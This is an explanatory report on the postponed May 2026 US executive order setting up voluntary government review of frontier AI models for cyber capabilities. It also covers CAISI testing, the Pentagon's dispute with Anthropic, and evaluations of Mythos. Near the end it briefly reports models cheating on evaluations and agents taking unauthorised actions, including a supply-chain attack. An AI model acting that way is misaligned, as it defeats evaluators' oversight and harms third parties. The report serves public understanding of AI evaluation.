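# Trump's postponed AI executive order of May 2026 and the voluntary review of frontier models

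## US federal AI policy before the cancelled signing

On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity, hours before the ceremony. The order set out a voluntary framework for AI companies to share new models with the government before public release, and the companies had already been briefed on it, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (Burg, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to American progress in AI. On June 2, Trump signed a nearly identical order. The main change, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), was that the government would get 30 days with the models instead of the 90 allowed in an earlier outline.

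Both versions dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and especially with those that can find and exploit flaws in software. The main example was Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The voluntary scheme caused a dispute partly because the federal government could require little of AI developers in the spring of 2026, and several of them were already giving it a great deal by agreement.

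### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. No statute gives the president a general power to issue one. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide written for Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress. Officials and agencies must then follow it. It mostly affects companies indirectly. House committee staff wrote in 1957 that such orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly" (reprinted in Congressional Research Service 2001).

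The leading case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman, facing a strike, ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed the seizure. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action. It is uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, a situation Jackson called a "zone of twilight". A president who defies Congress can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit.

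The president's authority to make developers submit their models for approval, without a statute behind the order, would be uncertain at best. The order Trump signed, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), avoids that problem. It directs officials to design a framework that developers may join, and it names no statute under which anyone could compel them to join.

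Executive orders can still have strong indirect effects, because the government is a very large customer and an order can change its purchasing terms. These effects can also be short-lived. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. A new president can likewise reverse any rule about AI models that rests on an executive order alone.

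A draft executive order has no legal effect until the president signs it. The Office of Management and Budget first circulates the text among the agencies for comment, following custom and a procedure that John F. Kennedy set down in 1962. The Justice Department then checks its legality, and the White House staff secretary confirms that the president's own offices agree to it. Presidents seldom take part in the drafting, Richards notes. At the end, they receive the text to sign and a memo on the points still in dispute.

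### From reporting duties to deregulation

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, imposed testing and reporting requirements on companies. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, noted that the legal authority for these requirements came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could also threaten national security, or that showed an intent to develop one. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set a provisional threshold: more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above it had to report

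- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what kept thieves away from them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do.

Until the government had written guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any on finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The 2023 requirements therefore already covered the concern behind the 2026 order. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

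Section 4.2 made these duties mandatory, but they only required sharing information. It did not give officials access to the models or require anyone to wait for permission before a release. The 2026 plan was voluntary, but it would have given the government temporary access to the models themselves.

Trump rescinded Biden's order through Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he issued Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he directed senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that hindered American "dominance" in AI, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action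 plan.

The Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan was mostly a programme for growth, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counted 103 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. But the plan also warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a passage that *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singled out for praise the day the plan appeared. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers. The administration had therefore endorsed government testing of frontier models ten months before the cancelled signing, but it had not yet set a timetable for that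 testing or issued an executive order dedicated to it.

In December 2025 Trump issued Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025) against state AI laws, which some states had passed while Congress had not settled on a national standard. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal funding and federal regulation. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money as far as the law allowed. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that might override state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its law on deceptive practices overrides state requirements.

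A lasting fix had to come from Congress, so Trump told two advisers to draft a bill that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. It would leave in place state laws on child safety, most data-centre questions, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

Trump's stated reason was that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Five months later, a draft order on government access to unreleased models would have surprised anyone who took that statement at face value.

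### Testing by agreement at CAISI

After Biden's reporting requirements ended, the government could get access to unreleased models mainly by asking developers for it. CAISI, which makes these requests, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, sixteen days before the cancelled signing, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

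NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines what the agreements cover. CAISI evaluates models before their public release and can continue testing them afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed its protections. Evaluators from across government may take part, some of the work can happen in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, provides regular feedback. By the date of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break the figure down, so it is unclear how many evaluations came early enough to influence a release.

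The Congressional Research Service observed that under the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST would get access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include other frontier developers. The three agreements of May 2026 extended coverage to more developers, but not to all of them. NIST's announcement also mentions no minimum testing period and no requirement that companies hold back a model or fix problems the evaluators find. It refers only to "voluntary product improvements".

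The order would have formalised this practice. It set a window for government access, gave officials 60 days to decide how capable a model must be to be covered, and gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, whereas the existing agreements ran through the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service interprets the signed version as broadly continuing the federal practice of voluntary evaluation. That seems right legally, because a developer with a CAISI agreement was already letting the government examine models before release, and the order would not have placed it under any further obligation.

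### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In spring 2026, AI developers' freedom to refuse government demands was in question because Anthropic had just refused one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, drawing on a later court opinion. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the military under contracts that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (secretary of war, in the administration's usage), directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

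According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth responded on February 27 and March 3 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barring defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

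The legal journalist Roger Parloff explains that Anthropic sued twice because Hegseth had made two designations at about the same time under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March. In August she ruled against the government, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. Lin described the evidence that the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

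In the Washington case, by contrast, which concerns a designation under a procurement-security law, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation while it heard the challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. The judges heard argument in the same week as the cancelled signing. Two of the three, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

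On September 25 the same two judges ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and defence work, even though the designation in the California case is unlawful.

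On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

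The dispute complicated the order on frontier models for both the government and developers. The government wanted early access to the most dangerous hacking models, but it had blacklisted Anthropic, which made the best-known one, Mythos. The two kept talking anyway. Burg noted that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April that he had been discussing Mythos with the administration. Other developers had seen Anthropic refuse a contract term, as it was entitled to do, and within a week the whole federal government was ordered to drop the company. That was bound to affect how they understood the word "voluntary".

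### The officials involved

Five people in and around the White House matter most in the events described below. David Sacks, a technology investor, signed the White House's July 2025 Action Plan as Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, also signed it. Scott Bessent is the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles is the White House chief of staff. Sean Cairncross is the National Cyber Director and runs the White House office for cyber policy (ONCD).

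The order Trump signed in June assigns work to the offices of Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and Kratsios. It does not mention the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, who had a role in both Orders 14179 and 14365.

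## The hacking abilities of new models and the alarm at the banks

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of several of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the same day. Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to prepare for this model and similar ones that might follow. O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that plans for an order on AI and cybersecurity came after Anthropic's announcement.

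### How a model finds and exploits a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers didn't intend. An exploit is a working attack that uses the mistake. A model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at building exploits, or the reverse, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, treats the two skills separately.

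*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for security flaws. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might go wrong, and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this as needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration that triggered it. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain a serious mistake. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

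The demonstration matters because language models can produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. If running it crashes the program, a human reviewer has much less to check.

A single flaw often gives an attacker very little, since modern systems have several layers of defence. A flaw in a web browser might let a malicious page run its own code, but only inside a compartment isolated from the rest of the computer. The attacker then needs a second flaw to escape and perhaps a third to gain an administrator's rights. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos linked four flaws into an attack that escaped both the browser's compartment and the operating system's. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two companies with early access, said they used the model's chains of flaws to decide which minor bugs to fix first, according to Epoch AI.

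Defenders and attackers do the same work until they have confirmed a flaw, at which point defenders write a patch and attackers write an exploit. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help, and that Anthropic did not train it specifically to hack. Developers who make their models better at programming should therefore expect them to get better at hacking too. The researchers compare this with the arrival of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Anthropic's team expects AI to end up favouring defenders in the same way, but was less confident about the period before that.

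### What Anthropic reported in April

Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker uses it.

The oldest flaw that Anthropic described was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The bug let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding bugs this old shows how good the search was, but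 the bugs were not necessarily dangerous. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg bug would be hard to turn into a working attack.

Comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, are better evidence of a jump. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts when given flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed in a later version. Mythos did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. In another test, the researchers ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos in the evening to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a working exploit the next morning.

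Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some documents so that it could later prove it had them at the time. It also hired security contractors to review a sample of 198 reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it. It wanted these organisations to repair their systems before other developers had models of similar ability. Anthropic said it would need safeguards that detect and block dangerous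 output before it could offer such models widely.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two types of test. One is capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

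The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network was an easy target in some respects, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone first gave it access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was unknown.

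Mythos kept improving up to the test's spending limit. The writer Drew Breunig concluded from this that, to secure a system, its owners must spend more on finding exploits than attackers will (cited in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done. AISI measures progress by the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, though AISI could not say whether they marked a faster trend or a one-time jump.

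Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because these ranges overlap, it is more certain that both models were ahead of the trend than how far apart they were. There is also reason to be cautious about such scores in general, because AISI reported in July that it had seen models cheat in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

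### The meeting at the Treasury

Many of the bank executives were already in Washington on April 7 for a meeting of their lobby group, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs received the summons. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, a bank that was one of the launch partners with early access to Mythos, could not attend. Regulators classify all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one of them could endanger the wider financial system.

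Bessent and Powell's remarks to the bank CEOs are known only in outline. People familiar with the meeting said the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Bessent had gone "through the cyber risks" with the bankers. No account mentions a specific plot or a breach at a bank. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and was unrelated to the administration's fight with Anthropic. The Bank of Canada held a similar discussion with Canadian lenders that Friday.

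None of the examples in Anthropic's announcement involved a bank's own systems, but banks have the weaknesses that a model like Mythos is suited to exploit. They depend on the same operating systems, browsers and encryption software as everyone else, and large banks often keep core systems running for decades. They also share suppliers, so one flaw in a widely used product can expose many banks at once. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo to companies in general, warns that small suppliers with few security staff are a particular danger. It also says that patching is slow because a company needs a complete list of its devices and programs, trained people to test each patch before installing it, and a way to check that every machine was patched.

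Sometimes the company cannot install the patch. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet, which thousands of other products contain. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that staff at a large US power company once asked him to update an outdated copy that their scanner had flagged. He could not help because another supplier had built that copy into its own product, and only that supplier could safely replace it. A bank with hundreds of suppliers can easily end up in the same position.

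Hassett also said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentioned discussions with the government but gave missing safeguards as the reason for the delay. The two explanations are compatible, but in Hassett's account the government had a say over the timing of the release. White House officials soon rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, citing security concerns, while the NSA was already using the model, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with partners that included the US government, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing*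 (2026). The government was therefore informally reviewing one company's model before any order provided for it.

Bessent kept pushing for faster action to protect infrastructure and the financial system, which put him in conflict with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026).

### Patching before the wider release

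After someone finds a flaw, people have to confirm it, tell whoever maintains the software, write a fix, and get users to install it. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it until users install the fix. With Mythos, finding flaws took much less effort, but most of the later work still depended on people.

Anthropic published the first figures on May 22, the day after Trump cancelled the signing, in an update to its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 such flaws to their maintainers. Only 75 had a patch, partly because most of the reports were recent and a serious bug took two weeks to fix on average. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not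 keep up.

Organisations that were fixing their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. This supports giving early access to the companies that write and run important software, since they can act on what they find without waiting for anyone else.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that publishing a patch creates a risk, because it reveals the flaw to attackers before many machines have installed the fix. A capable model shortens the time an attacker needs to develop an exploit from the patch. Defenders therefore need time to install patches as well as write them before such models become common.

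The order was an attempt to provide that time. The government and defenders in sectors such as finance and healthcare would get early access to the models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A clearinghouse under the Treasury would coordinate the patching. When Trump signed the later version, the White House said its purpose was to secure critical infrastructure and government networks.

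Whether 90 days, or 30, would be long enough depends partly on what other developers release. OpenAI had a model near Mythos's level within weeks, and one company's delay doesn't protect anyone once a rival sells an equally capable model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, take longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI described this gap as the time defenders have to prepare. Counting from April, a gap of 4 to 7 months would mean an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned, however, that its results did not predict whether open models would match the latest jump in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary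 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in July, was still significantly below the newest frontier models.

Both proposed review windows were shorter than that gap. The 90 days in the May draft matched the software industry's usual period between finding a flaw and disclosing it. Ninety days is enough time for a bank or a browser maker to fix its own worst problems, but the figures from May suggest it is far too short to clear the backlog of flaws in open-source software.

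### The sceptics and later events

The security expert Bruce Schneier thought Anthropic had mostly achieved a publicity success. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". He also complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

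Much of the evidence on finding flaws supports Schneier. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing funded a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the bugs that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known bug may be easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Mythos had a large lead in building exploits, which Schneier's objection does not address.

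Curl became the sceptics' favourite example. Mythos reported five flaws in it, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools he had used before. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos could find. Later events make it doubtful that so little was left to find. The curl release planned for October 14 fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of high severity, although Stenberg did not say how many AI had found. In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 more reports. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted five real vulnerabilities among them, all of low severity, and 36 ordinary bugs. His team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low number of vulnerabilities.

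Other projects show a similar pattern. Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By September Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. (Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not resolve the mismatch.) Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The April figure of 89% agreement came from contractors hired by Anthropic. The maintainers' ratings are probably a better guide, since maintainers know how people use their software. Even by their ratings, about half of these flaws were serious.

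The feared wave of attacks had not appeared by the middle of the year. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, which was about the normal rate. VulnCheck traced one exploited flaw to Project Glasswing.

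These numbers are evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, including disaster after the launch of GPT-5.5. They are weaker evidence about Mythos, because Anthropic had kept it from the public for most of that period. The share of flaws that attackers use can also fall because researchers publish more flaws. Epoch AI expected that wide access to Mythos's abilities would force everyone to patch much faster or face many more successful attacks. That prediction went untested in the first half of 2026.

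Anthropic launched a stronger model, Mythos 5, in June. Epoch AI described its improvement on hacking benchmarks as modest. By October the company was offering vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking requests. The debate had mostly been about what criminals might do with such models, but during a routine hacking test AISI found that AI agents had themselves taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) without approval.

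## What the draft order would have done

Politico published the seven-page May draft in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) on the morning of May 22, one day after Trump called off the signing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reprints the whole text from a copy supplied by someone with knowledge of the negotiations. The draft was still dated "May XX, 2026", so the version prepared for Trump to sign on May 21 may have been slightly later. It is unlikely to have differed much, because the order he signed on June 2 is so close to the leaked text. That similarity also means that much of the legal commentary on the signed order applies to the draft.

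The draft had five sections. Section 1 was a statement of purpose, mostly in praise of the AI industry, and Section 5 held the standard legal provisions. Section 2 would have required government agencies to improve the country's cyber defences, and Section 4 dealt with prosecuting hackers. Section 3 contained the review of frontier models, which caused nearly all of the dispute.

### How a review would have worked

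Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to build the review system, so reviews could not have started at signing. The officials were the treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which defends civilian networks). The three had to consult National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the director of NIST. If Trump had signed on May 21, the system would have been due on July 20. The draft does not mention CAISI, the NIST office that already tested unreleased models.

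The process would begin when a developer asked the government whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model". The draft gave officials no power to demand a model from a company that did not ask. It also set no deadline for their answer, so a slow reply could delay the start of the review.

The agencies would have developed a "classified benchmarking process", a standard set of tasks that gives comparable scores for different models, and chosen the level at which a model became covered. The tests would have measured only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was dangerous in some other way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, would not have been covered for that reason.

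The director of the NSA would have made the decision after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the director of CISA and other representatives of the Pentagon. They would only have advised, so none of them could have overruled the NSA. The treasury secretary was not on this list, despite being one of the three officials in charge of building the system.

It is less clear what the NSA director would decide. Read strictly, the sentence lets the director choose the threshold, and no other sentence assigns anyone to apply it to a particular model. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), reads the same passage of the signed order as giving the NSA the final say on which models qualify. That is the sensible reading, because otherwise nobody would have the authority to decide whether a model qualifies.

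Other laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, notes that California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ operations, the figure that Biden chose in 2023. A developer can work out before training whether a model will reach that threshold, which it can't do with a classified score. The draft allowed agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the threshold might never become public. Latham & Watkins therefore advised companies with strong cyber models to ask the government about it.

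A test of hacking ability matches the worry behind the order better than a count of operations does, but it is harder to design. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen points out that a model that looks unremarkable on its own can become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks. Nguyen would test the whole system, whereas the draft referred only to "AI models". If officials define the category too narrowly, dangerous models will escape review, but too broad a definition will overload the few people who can do the testing. The result could also depend on how much testers spend, because Mythos kept improving up to the spending limit in the British tests, so the budget could determine whether a model meets the threshold.

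Under the draft, once the NSA found that a model was covered, its developer could give the government access for up to 90 days. A former federal official who had seen a late draft told CyberScoop that companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier government evaluations, explaining what they expected their models to do. The official said the government now felt ready to test the models alone.

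The draft did not define "access." Officials might use the model, with or without its safeguards, through a connection to the developer's computers, or they might get a copy of the weights. Handing over the weights carries by far the most risk for a developer, since whoever holds them can run the model without the company. Latham & Watkins expected the limits on access to weights to be a major factor in many companies' decisions about whether to take part.

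In return, the developer would have received protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, cybersecurity requirements, safeguards against "insider risk" (government staff who steal or leak), and limits on how officials could use and disclose what they received. The draft left the agencies to work out all of these and required only that they be "appropriate". The draft also included the usual provision that an executive order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so if an official leaked a company's secrets, the company would have had to sue under a contract or some other law.

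The draft set no standard that a model had to meet to pass the review. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal a day before the planned signing, that the order would postpone deciding what to do about a model that officials found dangerous. The leaked text supports this. Officials could tell a developer that its model was alarming, but Section 3 gave them no power to order repairs or stop the release.

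In the last step, the developer and the government would together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that would get the model early to secure their own systems. The aim was to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. With Project Glasswing, Anthropic had picked its own partners and the White House had objected afterwards. The draft would have given the government a regular part in the choice, but it set no criteria for partners and no procedure for disagreements between the two sides.

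The draft also left foreign governments' access unclear. A person in the tech industry asked whether sharing a model with Washington for up to 90 days would keep a company from sharing it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. The draft did not prohibit that, but the window ended with release to "other trusted partners", which suggests that the US government counted as the first of them. If Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the others, it would have had to wait until the window ended.

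### When the 90 days would have started and ended

The draft counted the 90 days back from the date on which the developer planned to release the model "to other trusted partners", which would normally come before public release. Many accounts, including CyberScoop's on the day of the cancellation, describe the 90 days as a period before public release instead. The Washington Times (2026) noted the difference as soon as the text leaked, and Latham & Watkins made the same point about the 30-day window in the signed order.

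Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software companies on September 1. With a 90-day window, government access could begin on June 3. With the signed order's 30-day window, it could begin on August 2. Tech companies had pushed for 14 days, according to a wire story carried by NDTV, and that would have moved the start to August 18.

Suppose the partners need a month to repair their systems, so the public gets the model on October 1. Under the draft, the government could have had access from June 3, 120 days before the public launch. Press reports mistakenly said the 90 days ran to public release, which would have put the start of government access at July 3. That mistake leaves out a month of early access in this example, and more if the partners take longer. The draft put no limit on the time between release to partners and release to everyone else.

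The distinction would have mattered for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partners on April 7 but did not release to the public. A window that ended with public release would have had no end date, while one that ended with release to partners would have opened on January 7.

Two phrases in the provision favoured the developer. Access was for "up to" 90 days, so a company that offered the government a single week would still have been within the framework. The end of the window also depended on when the company planned to release the model, and the draft gave no official the power to move that date. Some developers release a model straight to the public without a partner stage, and the draft did not specify which date they should count from. Presumably they would have used the public launch.

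### What happened to a developer who declined

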